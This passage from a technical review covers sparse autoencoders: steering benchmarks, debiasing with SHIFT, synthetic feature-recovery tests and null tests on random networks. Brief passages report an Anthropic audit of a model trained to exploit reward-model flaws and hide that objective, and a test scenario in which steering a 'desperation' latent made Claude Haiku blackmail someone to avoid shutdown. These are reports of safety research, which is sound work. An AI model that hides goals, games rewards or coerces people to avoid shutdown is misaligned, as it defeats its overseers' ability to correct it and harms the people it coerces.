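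Arad and colleagues measure a latent's effect with an "output score":

1. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turn the latent up strongly.
3. Find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. The score is the token's probability, reduced if its rank is low, minus the same quantity without steering.

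This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. In a random sample of latents from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in early layers mostly responded to particular input tokens and had output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in late layers, and few latents scored high on both.

On AxBench, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 scored an average of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, roughly three times the published SAE results. The layer 31 average beats ReFT-r1, but not LoRA or LoReFT. Arad and colleagues report the layer 20 average as 90.7% of the best comparable method's score, which matches the ratio to LoRA's 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, and the layer 20 average is 87% of that.

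Better selection explains only part of the improvement. When Arad and colleagues reran AxBench's SAE test without any filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387, compared with the published 0.191 and 0.140. So about three-quarters of the gain at layer 31 came from rerunning the test. They suggest the scores differed because they drew different instructions or because the language model's ratings are unstable. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the other methods' averages include all the concepts. A user who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that no latent for it passes the filter.

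Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected the labels were at fault. They relabelled Gemma Scope latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it fired, then checked how well a threshold on that share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum.

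When steering strength was tuned separately for each latent, the average score on several forums was about equal to AxBench's LoRA score, though still below prompting. The scores may be this high partly because the tags are easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with them than with the original labels. But the selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so the method seems to find latents that are better for steering.

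Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the output score from their method made only a modest difference. The two replies agree that AxBench underestimated what SAEs can do, but differ on how much the output score matters. Neither shows that SAEs steer better than the alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for checking what a latent means than in production.

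Choosing which latents to steer with remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly associated with a behavior are not always the best for steering, and that latents pointing in a similar direction to a linear probe can work about as well. If an SAE splits a concept among several latents, steering with only one of them may miss part of the concept.

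Anthropic researchers also found that latents that look alike can have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, studied latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of later layers instead of reconstructing its own input. Two of its latents fired on "green" and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the color of grass from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The second latent was connected to later latents for color codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the researchers asked for green's color code.

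The team then made 10 groups of three to five similar latents, with one in each group that affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that most activated each latent. Adding information about the latent's connections to later ones improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens it promotes improved it to 0.355. So the examples people usually read to interpret a latent are little help in predicting which of several similar latents will steer the model.

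### Removing gender from a classifier

Editing can work even if no single latent is a good steering direction, because a user can remove many latents at once. The best-known example is SHIFT, the method behind SAEBench's SCR metric. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, using biographies of male professors and female nurses, the same kind of biased data as in SCR.

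The team found the 67 latents that mattered most to the classifier, read examples for each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They did not use gender labels or biographies of male nurses and female professors to choose which latents to remove.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
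|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 41.5% |
| Classifier that sees only similarities to a list of concepts | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Training on the balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The groups are male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well on average as a classifier trained only on unbiased data. It also beat the neuron method, even though that method used labels that SHIFT didn't have. The team had tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

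*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a much simpler method that works as well as SHIFT. At the model's layer 1, deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased data and training a new classifier gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group. At layer 4, which SHIFT's classifier used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%.

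The post also shows that SHIFT itself was close to deleting words. Of the 55 latents, 10 came from the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but not yet processed it in context. Removing only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy, and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for removing only the other 45. The experiment shows that a person can find and remove an unwanted signal by reading latents, but not that this works for a concept that has no telltale words.

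SHIFT has an advantage that these scores don't measure. A person reading the latents might discover that gender is the problem, whereas someone deleting gendered words has to know that already. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers had created the bias themselves.

### Blocking regular expressions

In a more practical case, the company Benchify was using a language model to write software tests. It wanted the model to avoid regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text, because tests that used them raised more false alarms. The prompt was already long, and stressing this instruction made the model neglect others.

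Tilde Research's *Sieve* (2024) used SAEs to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct away from writing regular expressions. Training the SAEs on the model's activations took about a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, and roughly nine hours on an A100. The team found latents that fired when the model was about to write a regular expression, and steered only when those latents fired. This caused fewer side effects than steering all the time would, and it worked better than steering with directions from linear probes.

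SAEs had an advantage here because good labelled examples were scarce. It is hard to collect pairs of programs that differ only in whether they use a regular expression. This seems more like a nuisance than a fundamental obstacle, though, and someone skilled at making synthetic data might train a better probe.

The team also hadn't tried generating a test, checking it for regular expressions and retrying if it contained any. If 10% of tests contain them, this takes an average of 1.11 attempts per usable test. With 20 independent rules, each broken 10% of the time, it would take 8.2 attempts, so steering might make more sense. Adam Karvonen, one of the researchers, agreed that retrying was a strong baseline and expected it to work well. Benchify had not put the SAE system into production.

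### Concepts nobody has specified

In all these tasks, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for a way to detect, add or remove it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts the researcher doesn't already have in mind. Researchers have many other ways to find a direction for a known concept. When they don't yet know the concept, they can't label examples to train a linear probe, but they can search the list of candidates that an SAE provides.

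An "unknown" concept here can be a familiar one whose relevance the researcher doesn't know in advance. For example, a researcher may not know that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks.

Movva, Peng and colleagues had already built a tool for this kind of question, described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). They train an SAE on embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text, and select the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks. A language model then describes what the texts activating each latent have in common. In speeches from the US Congress, for example, one latent fired on complaints that Congress was failing to act. Each description is a hypothesis that researchers can test on new texts.

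They compared this with topic models and with methods in which a language model proposes hypotheses directly. On synthetic datasets with known correct hypotheses, the SAE method's F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than any alternative's. On real datasets, such as headlines and speeches, it found about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses and needed 10 to 100 times less computation than recent methods based on language models. The same five researchers wrote the position paper, so its main example is their own tool, but they compared it with methods designed for the same job.

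The failures described earlier also matter less for discovery than for monitoring, where missing a quarter of cases could make a monitor useless. A latent that mixes two concepts or misses a quarter of the relevant texts can still lead researchers to a good hypothesis, and a test on new data will weed out most of the bad ones. But if researchers find no latent that leads to a hypothesis, they can't conclude that there is nothing to find, because the SAE may not have learned the relevant concept.

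Finding unknown concepts matters most when people are checking whether a model is safe. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data, and attempts to get the model to reveal it. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not find the objective.

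This is a better test of discovery than most because the organizers knew the answer and the investigators didn't. It doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, since the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained text about the flaws. Comparing teams that differed only in whether they had an SAE would provide stronger evidence.

Peng and colleagues' examples of successful discovery also include research that traces how a language model produces an answer. Much of that research uses transcoders, which they classify as SAEs. Tracing can reveal unexpected steps, such as a model representing "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it starts writing the line, but there is often no other method to compare it with.

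Peng and colleagues' argument explains the pattern of results well, but the negative results still matter. When difference-in-means steers better than a latent with the same label, either the SAE has found a worse direction for that concept or the latent is mislabeled. Either problem could mislead someone using the SAE for discovery. They accept that SAEs may still become competitive for known concepts, and point to some recent positive results.

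### How laboratories use SAEs now

Google DeepMind deprioritised fundamental SAE research in March 2025 but still released Gemma Scope 2 that December. It is a large collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Outside researchers can use these SAEs and transcoders without paying to train their own.

In the same month, Neel Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the DeepMind team was no longer trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would instead choose problems related to safety and measure progress on tasks with a clear result, so SAEs would be judged by how much they helped with each task. One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

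Goodfire once promoted steering with latents as a more powerful alternative to prompting and fine-tuning. In a February 2026 update to *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, the company announced that it had deprecated its SAE demo and its API. Goodfire's detector for personal data at Rakuten uses SAE latents to classify text rather than to steer the model.

Researchers at Anthropic still use learned dictionaries to investigate particular behaviors. In work from May 2026, Goel and colleagues studied several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the latents had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it, and it was the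 only one that made the model commit blackmail when the team turned it up. They say this kind of analysis helps them decide which latents to monitor.

Goel and colleagues present these results as preliminary. Even when given the most information about each latent, Opus often failed to rank the right one first. The researchers see particular promise in using a latent's connections to improve automatic descriptions of what it does.

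## How well do SAEs recover features in larger synthetic tests?

In 2026, two teams went back to synthetic data, where they could compare each latent's direction with the true feature directions. Their tests were much harder than the Conjecture team's, which had two features per dimension.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. The features activated independently, with an average of 20 active on each input and strengths around 1. The team trained four kinds of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) and gave each the correct width and L0. Like the Conjecture team, they measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction.

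In the first version of the test, all the features were equally common. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

An SAE with the wrong directions can explain this much because 3,200 directions fill a 100-dimensional space densely. Even if the directions are random, the closest one to a given activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Later subtractions remove less, but even at 8% each, 20 of them would remove about 80% in total. An ordinary SAE can't search one direction at a time like this, but it can adjust its directions during training. So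 explaining 67% of the variance in this test is very weak evidence that an SAE has found the features.

In the second version, the most common features fired on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages count a very rare feature the same as a common one. Given the frequencies the team used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. So if the TopK SAE found the most common features, the ones it missed were hardly ever active. Missing them would matter little for learning what a model usually represents, but it would be a serious problem for someone looking for a dangerous feature that rarely fires.

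Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did best because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK SAEs also recovered the most features in the smaller tests by Song and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues. But the suggested explanation doesn't easily account for the failure of BatchTopK, which differs from TopK only in letting the number of active latents vary between inputs. The number of active features in the data also varied, so BatchTopK should have suited the data at least as well as TopK. Korznikov and colleagues later call TopK's success an artefact of the simple set-up, because TopK had no such advantage on a language model when they compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had parts frozen at random values.

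### How hard was the test?

The compressed-sensing estimate from earlier, about *k* ln(*m*/*k*) dimensions for *k* active features out of *m*, gives 20 × ln 160 for this test, or about 101. The activations had 100. The other tests are further from the limit:

| Setting | Features | Active at once | Dimensions needed, roughly | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's 2022 test | 512 | 5 | 23 | 256 |
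| The 3,200-feature test | 3,200 | 20 | 101 | 100 |
| The 16,384-feature test described below | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 768 |
| A hypothetical language model | 1,000,000 | 100 | 920 | 4,096 |

The last row uses an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with activations of a typical size for a language model. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it can't show that the 3,200-feature test was impossible, but it does suggest that the test left much less room for error than a language model might.

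Recovering features is harder still for an SAE's encoder, because it computes each latent from a single dot product. In the 3,200-feature test, the active features shift the readout of an inactive one by roughly 0.5, while a typical active feature has a strength of 1. At least 50 of the roughly 3,180 inactive features would then look as strong as a typical active one, so even an encoder with perfect directions couldn't reliably pick out the 20 active features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a similar comparison for their language model example, where reading the features linearly would take about 20,000 dimensions instead of 920.

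But the difficulty doesn't fully explain why the three SAEs failed. The TopK SAE had the same kind of encoder and found nearly all the directions when the features were equally common, so the data contained enough information to learn them. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. The correlations probably would make it harder, but a realistic test might also have more dimensions per active feature, which would make it easier.

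### A synthetic model with hierarchy and correlation

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, includes several of the conditions that cause SAEs to learn the wrong features. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It produces each activation as follows:

1. Draw 16,384 correlated random numbers, one for each feature, and switch on every feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds make some features much more common than others. The frequencies follow a Zipfian pattern, falling roughly as one over the square root of a feature's rank, with limits of 40% and 0.05%.
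2. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. Each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. Switch off any child whose parent is off, and if several children of one parent are on, keep one at random.
3. Give each active feature a strength, averaging 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. Scale each child's strength with its parent's.
4. Add up the feature directions, weighted by their strengths, and add a constant vector.

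In step 1, the correlated numbers directly determine which features fire, without the separate coin flips that may have left the Conjecture team's features independent.

On average, 34 features are active, about 25 of them among the 4,096 most common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect any SAE trained on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. Training an SAE of this size on 200 million activations takes 15–20 minutes on a single GPU.

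They measure the learned directions with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the one-to-one score that Song and colleagues used. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the MCC is the average similarity of the pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m,N)}\sum_{(i,j)} |d_i \cdot w_j|$$

Here *m* is the number of latents, *N* is the number of features, and the sum runs over the pairs of feature directions $d_i$ and decoder directions $w_j$, all of length 1. With 4,096 latents there are 4,096 pairs, so the score doesn't penalise an SAE for the 12,288 features it has no room for. Random directions would score about 0.15.

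The MCC doesn't measure when latents fire, so the benchmark also computes an F1 score. This score treats each latent as a detector of the feature closest to its decoder direction, and counts the latent as firing whenever its output is above zero. Suppose a latent points exactly along a parent feature but, because of absorption, doesn't fire on a quarter of the inputs where the parent is on. Its contribution to the MCC could still be 1. If it never fires when the parent is off, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.75, for an F1 of 0.86.

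### Better latents, worse reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, with five runs at each setting. *SynthSAEBench* lists these averages at an L0 of 25:

| SAE | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

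Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but nearly the worst reconstruction, much as they had on SAEBench. Matching Pursuit SAEs, a newer design, had the best reconstruction but the lowest F1, so ranking these SAEs by explained variance would put the least reliable feature detectors first.

The comparison also depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK and JumpReLU rise to an F1 of about 0.82, while Matryoshka falls to 0.86. The benchmark's documentation attributes the improvement in BatchTopK and JumpReLU to absorption, which lets an SAE describe an input with fewer latents than there are active features. Raising L0 makes latents miss their features less often but fire more often when those features are absent, so no L0 was best on both measures.

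Linear probes, one for each of the 4,096 most common features, had an average F1 of 0.974, higher than any SAE. The probes were trained with labels from a set of 2 million activations, a fifth of which were held out, and each probe had its own tuned firing threshold. The SAE latents all used a threshold of zero, so tuning one for each latent might have narrowed the gap.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on the same synthetic model and got a different ranking. At *k* = 20, Matryoshka had the lowest MMCS, 0.31, and TopK the highest, 0.64. MMCS isn't directly comparable with MCC, because it can include features for which an SAE has no latent. If an SAE with 4,096 latents learned 4,096 features perfectly, its MMCS over all 16,384 features would be only about 0.35. TopK's higher score suggests that they used wider SAEs or averaged over a different set of features.

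The two groups may have reached conflicting results on Matryoshka SAEs because they trained them differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many Matryoshka latents died at low L0 and designed a new loss term to revive them. Korznikov and colleagues used the settings from their smaller test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK SAEs, so their results don't contradict TopK's lead.

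### How Matching Pursuit uses the overlap

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It chooses latents one at a time, starting with the whole activation as the remainder *r* and repeating these steps *k* times:

1. Find the latent *j* whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with *r*.
2. Add that dot product to the latent's output.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution, replacing *r* with $r - (w_j \cdot r)\,w_j$.

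Matching Pursuit chooses each latent based on what the earlier ones have left unexplained, so it can find codes that a single pass through an ordinary encoder would miss. It can also reconstruct an input very well using the wrong latents. When features 1 and 3 are active in the pentagon, together they look like feature 2, so Matching Pursuit would choose only latent 2. Its reconstruction would be perfect, even though both active features would be missing from the code.

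Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of overlap between feature directions by keeping the 16,384 features and varying the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap grew, the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more of the variance, even though its MCC and F1 fell, while the other SAEs explained less.

The geometry makes this plausible. In 1,536 dimensions, the random direction closest to a given activation, out of 4,096, has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it, so subtracting that component removes less than 1% of the activation's squared length. In 256 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.22 and the same step removes about 5%, so a wrong latent improves the reconstruction much more when there are fewer dimensions. The narrow dictionary probably makes the problem worse. About nine of the active features on a typical input are outside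 the 4,096 most common, and an SAE without latents for them can use other latents to approximate their contribution.

### Is a linear encoder too weak?

The Matching Pursuit result complicates an older argument for stronger encoders. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) compares an SAE with sparse coding, which searches for the best code separately for each input. An SAE instead learns one encoder and uses it for every input, which is called amortisation. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best codes such an encoder can produce and the best codes an unrestricted search could find.

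They proved that this gap can't be zero for an SAE whose encoder is a matrix followed by a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU. The theorem assumes that there are more features than dimensions, that at least two can be active together, and that compressed sensing could recover every code. The encoder may have thousands of latents, but their values before the nonlinearity are a linear function of the activation, so they can vary in only as many independent ways as the activation has dimensions. That isn't enough to produce the right code for every combination of features.

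A ReLU latent has the same limitation as the linear probes that couldn't isolate a weak feature 1 in the pentagon. But the theorem covers every possible sparse combination and doesn't determine the size of the gap, so an SAE could still do well on the common ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) therefore attributes the gap to both the encoder's design and how well it has been trained.

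O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They separated two jobs that an SAE has to do together, learning the directions and finding the codes:

- **True codes known.** They trained encoders directly to predict the codes. The best encoder with an extra hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder on a version of MCC that compares codes instead of directions.
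- **True directions known.** They fixed the decoder at the right answer and trained only the encoder. The extra layer again helped by nearly 10%, and a search for each input did best.
- **Neither known.** Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods on the codes. It and the encoder with an extra layer both learned directions about 10% better than the SAE's. Replacing the trained SAE's encoder with a search made little difference.

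The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. These results support the theorem. However, half the feature strengths were negative, which may have put ReLU latents at the same disadvantage as in the test by Song and colleagues.

They also tried the extra-layer encoder on GPT-2 Small. Its latents had a median automated interpretability score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. The team didn't know why the difference was so large, but the result is evidence against the worry that a stronger encoder must produce less natural latents. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes efficient algorithms for closing the gap as crucial for progress.

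O'Neill and colleagues found that more search improved recovery, but on SynthSAEBench the method with the most search, Matching Pursuit, had the worst F1. The data may explain much of the difference. In the smaller tests, the dictionary had room for every feature and none of the features were related. In SynthSAEBench, there are only a quarter as many latents as features, and the features form a hierarchy. Part of the activation is therefore always left unexplained, and a stronger search can fit that part with the wrong latents. Matching Pursuit also differs from an ordinary SAE in other ways, such as having no threshold, so its low F1 can't be attributed to the stronger search alone.

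In tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, search didn't make up for an SAE having learned the wrong directions. A better encoder is therefore most likely to help if it changes which directions the SAE learns during training.

### A small amount of search

Chanin later asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to raise the SynthSAEBench scores by running its own experiments (*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, 2026). Within about two days, and with occasional suggestions from him, it increased the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the linear probes, and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84.

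One of Claude's changes came from LISTA, a 2010 method for approximating sparse coding with a neural network. The SAE encodes the activation, computes the error in its reconstruction, and passes that error back through the encoder. It then adds 0.3 times the result to the latents' original values and selects the active latents again. One correction worked best. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well, as also happened with Matching Pursuit.

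A reader who had given Claude agents the same task reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different correction. This correction switches off any active latent that contributes little to the reconstruction, which removed about a third of the active latents.

These scores show that an SAE can match linear probes on this benchmark without labels. They are less informative about SAEs in general, because Claude chose its changes to the SAE based on their scores on a single synthetic model. Chanin suspected that Claude had overfitted the changes to that model and planned to test them on synthetic models with different properties. His early results on language models were mixed. The LISTA correction seemed to break SAEs at a weight of 0.3, and at lower weights he couldn't distinguish its effect from noise.

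### Are the SAEs at fault?

SAEs fail on SynthSAEBench as well as on language models, even though every feature in SynthSAEBench is a single direction by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not a flaw in the linear representation hypothesis. They are responding to the common suggestion that SAEs fail on language models because the models don't store concepts as single directions.

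The first half of this conclusion is well supported. SAEs can fail even when the hypothesis is true, so their failures on language models aren't good evidence against it. But the experiment can't show that the hypothesis is true of language models, or how much of an SAE's failure there comes from nonlinear structure. The SAE's own limitations and nonlinear structure could both contribute.

The width of the SAEs also explains some of the failure. They had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and at that width reconstruction training rewards hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of features that have no latent of their own. Chanin measured the effect by training a decoder of the same width on the true feature activity, as if the encoder were perfect, and its MCC was only about 0.87. The 0.79 that Matryoshka SAEs reached is therefore 0.21 below a perfect score but only about 0.08 below what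 reconstruction training allows at this width.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still consider the test fair because SAEs on language models are probably too narrow as well. They see learning clean features in a narrow dictionary as the problem to solve. In a later study, Chanin showed that a solution exists by building a perfect SAE of the same width from the 4,096 most common feature directions and their true activity, which gives an MCC and F1 of 1. Training on reconstruction error doesn't produce it. Width also can't fully explain the failures, since three of the four SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested failed with the correct number of latents.

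It is harder to judge whether the rest of the synthetic model is realistic, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or how much of their structure is hierarchical. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied several of these properties. Matryoshka SAEs usually had the best latents and Matching Pursuit SAEs the best reconstruction, but ordinary ReLU SAEs had the highest MCC when feature strengths varied a lot.

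As evidence of realism, the paper cites several patterns from language models that the benchmark reproduces, including the strong performance of Matryoshka SAEs and the lead of linear probes. This is encouraging, but the patterns were known beforehand. Matryoshka SAEs were designed to handle hierarchy, so we would expect them to do well on very hierarchical data. Correctly predicting which new methods will work on language models would be stronger evidence. Claude's changes were an early test of this, with mixed results.

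Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also call the benchmark a lower bound, meaning that a method that fails on it is very unlikely to work on a real language model. That would follow if the benchmark were easier than a language model in every way that matters, but it may be harder in some. They calculate that the benchmark's features overlap more than trillions of random directions would in a large modern language model. A method that is especially sensitive to overlap, like Matching Pursuit, might therefore do better on a language model than on the benchmark.

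The benchmark is easier in one respect, because it contains no features that need more than one dimension. It has nothing like GPT-2 small's circle of weekdays, or more complicated curves and surfaces. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add such structures, but they expect it to be difficult to score an SAE on them. MCC and F1 both match each latent to a single true direction, which a circle doesn't have.

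## Can the benchmarks tell a good SAE from a poor or random one?

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, so they rely on scores like those in SAEBench. Such a score is useful only if it is clearly lower for an SAE that can't have found what the model learned. An easy way to check this is the null test, in which researchers build a case with nothing to find and see how well it scores.

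### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the same model before any training
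- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a similar random model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent single tokens
- a control with the trained weights but a fresh random vector in place of every token, so that no word ever looks the same twice

They trained TopK SAEs at several layers of each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent, then used the explanation to predict whether marked tokens in other texts had activated that latent.

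In Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Explained variance followed a similar pattern, with the random versions generally closer to the trained model than to the control.

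Random networks can produce explainable latents because they preserve much of the structure of their input. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of features with directions $d_i$ and values $c_i$. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = \sum_i c_i\,(W d_i)$$

This is still a sparse sum with the same values, but in new directions. Text is already sparse because most words are rare, so an SAE trained on a random network can learn a latent for a single token. Such a latent is easy to explain. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent fired on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes.

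Random networks may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues generated synthetic data using the Conjecture team's procedure, along with Gaussian noise without features, and trained SAEs on both. The trade-off curve was much better for the data with features. When they passed both datasets through an untrained two-layer network before training the SAEs, most of that difference disappeared. These results suggest that a poor trade-off curve can show that raw noise lacks features, but can't reliably show this for a network's output.

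The team measured how many different tokens each latent responded to, looking for a difference that the interpretability scores had not shown. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if the model builds up more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

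The interpretability scores weren't exactly wrong, since a latent for "trainers" is easy to explain. But a high average doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned, or even that the SAE is a good one. On Pythia-1B, the team trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time, instead of 64 times as many and 32 active. These SAEs had clearly worse reconstructions but similar interpretability scores.

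The chess and Othello tests do not fail in this way. SAEs on models with random weights scored far below those on trained models. Heap and colleagues point out that games differ from text, because a useful concept in chess, such as a fork, need not be rare or correspond to any one token. A random network can pass on the word "trainers" from its input, but it would have to compute whether there is a fork, which it can't do.

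### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps a random decoder direction, while the encoder learns as usual.
- **Softly frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
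- **Frozen encoder.** Each latent keeps a random encoder direction. Training can change only the threshold at which it fires and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

The paper's headline scores for random baselines and fully trained SAEs are close: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (the RAVEL test). If these standard scores reflected learned features, the fully trained SAEs should have scored much higher.

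However, no single handicapped SAE achieved all three scores. The probing figure belongs to the fully frozen decoder, and the other two belong to the softly frozen one. These are the averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
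| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fully frozen versions do much worse on several tests. The frozen decoder loses most of its ability to edit facts, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents score above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. Even the softly frozen SAE leaves about 45% more variance unexplained than the fully trained one. Across two SAE designs, three sites in two language models and several kinds of random start, full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

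The softly frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn 37 degrees from its random start. A direction of length 1 can then consist of 0.8 of its starting direction plus 0.6 of any direction perpendicular to it. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training can bring it to a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. This partial match is possible even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of their 73,728 latents being able to turn far enough to match a given feature exactly is below 1 in 10<sup>315</sup>.

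They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. They take this as evidence that these two scores depend little on the directions. But a decoder frozen at the same kind of random start had an explained variance of 0.43 and an editing score of 0.56, so even a small movement makes a large difference.

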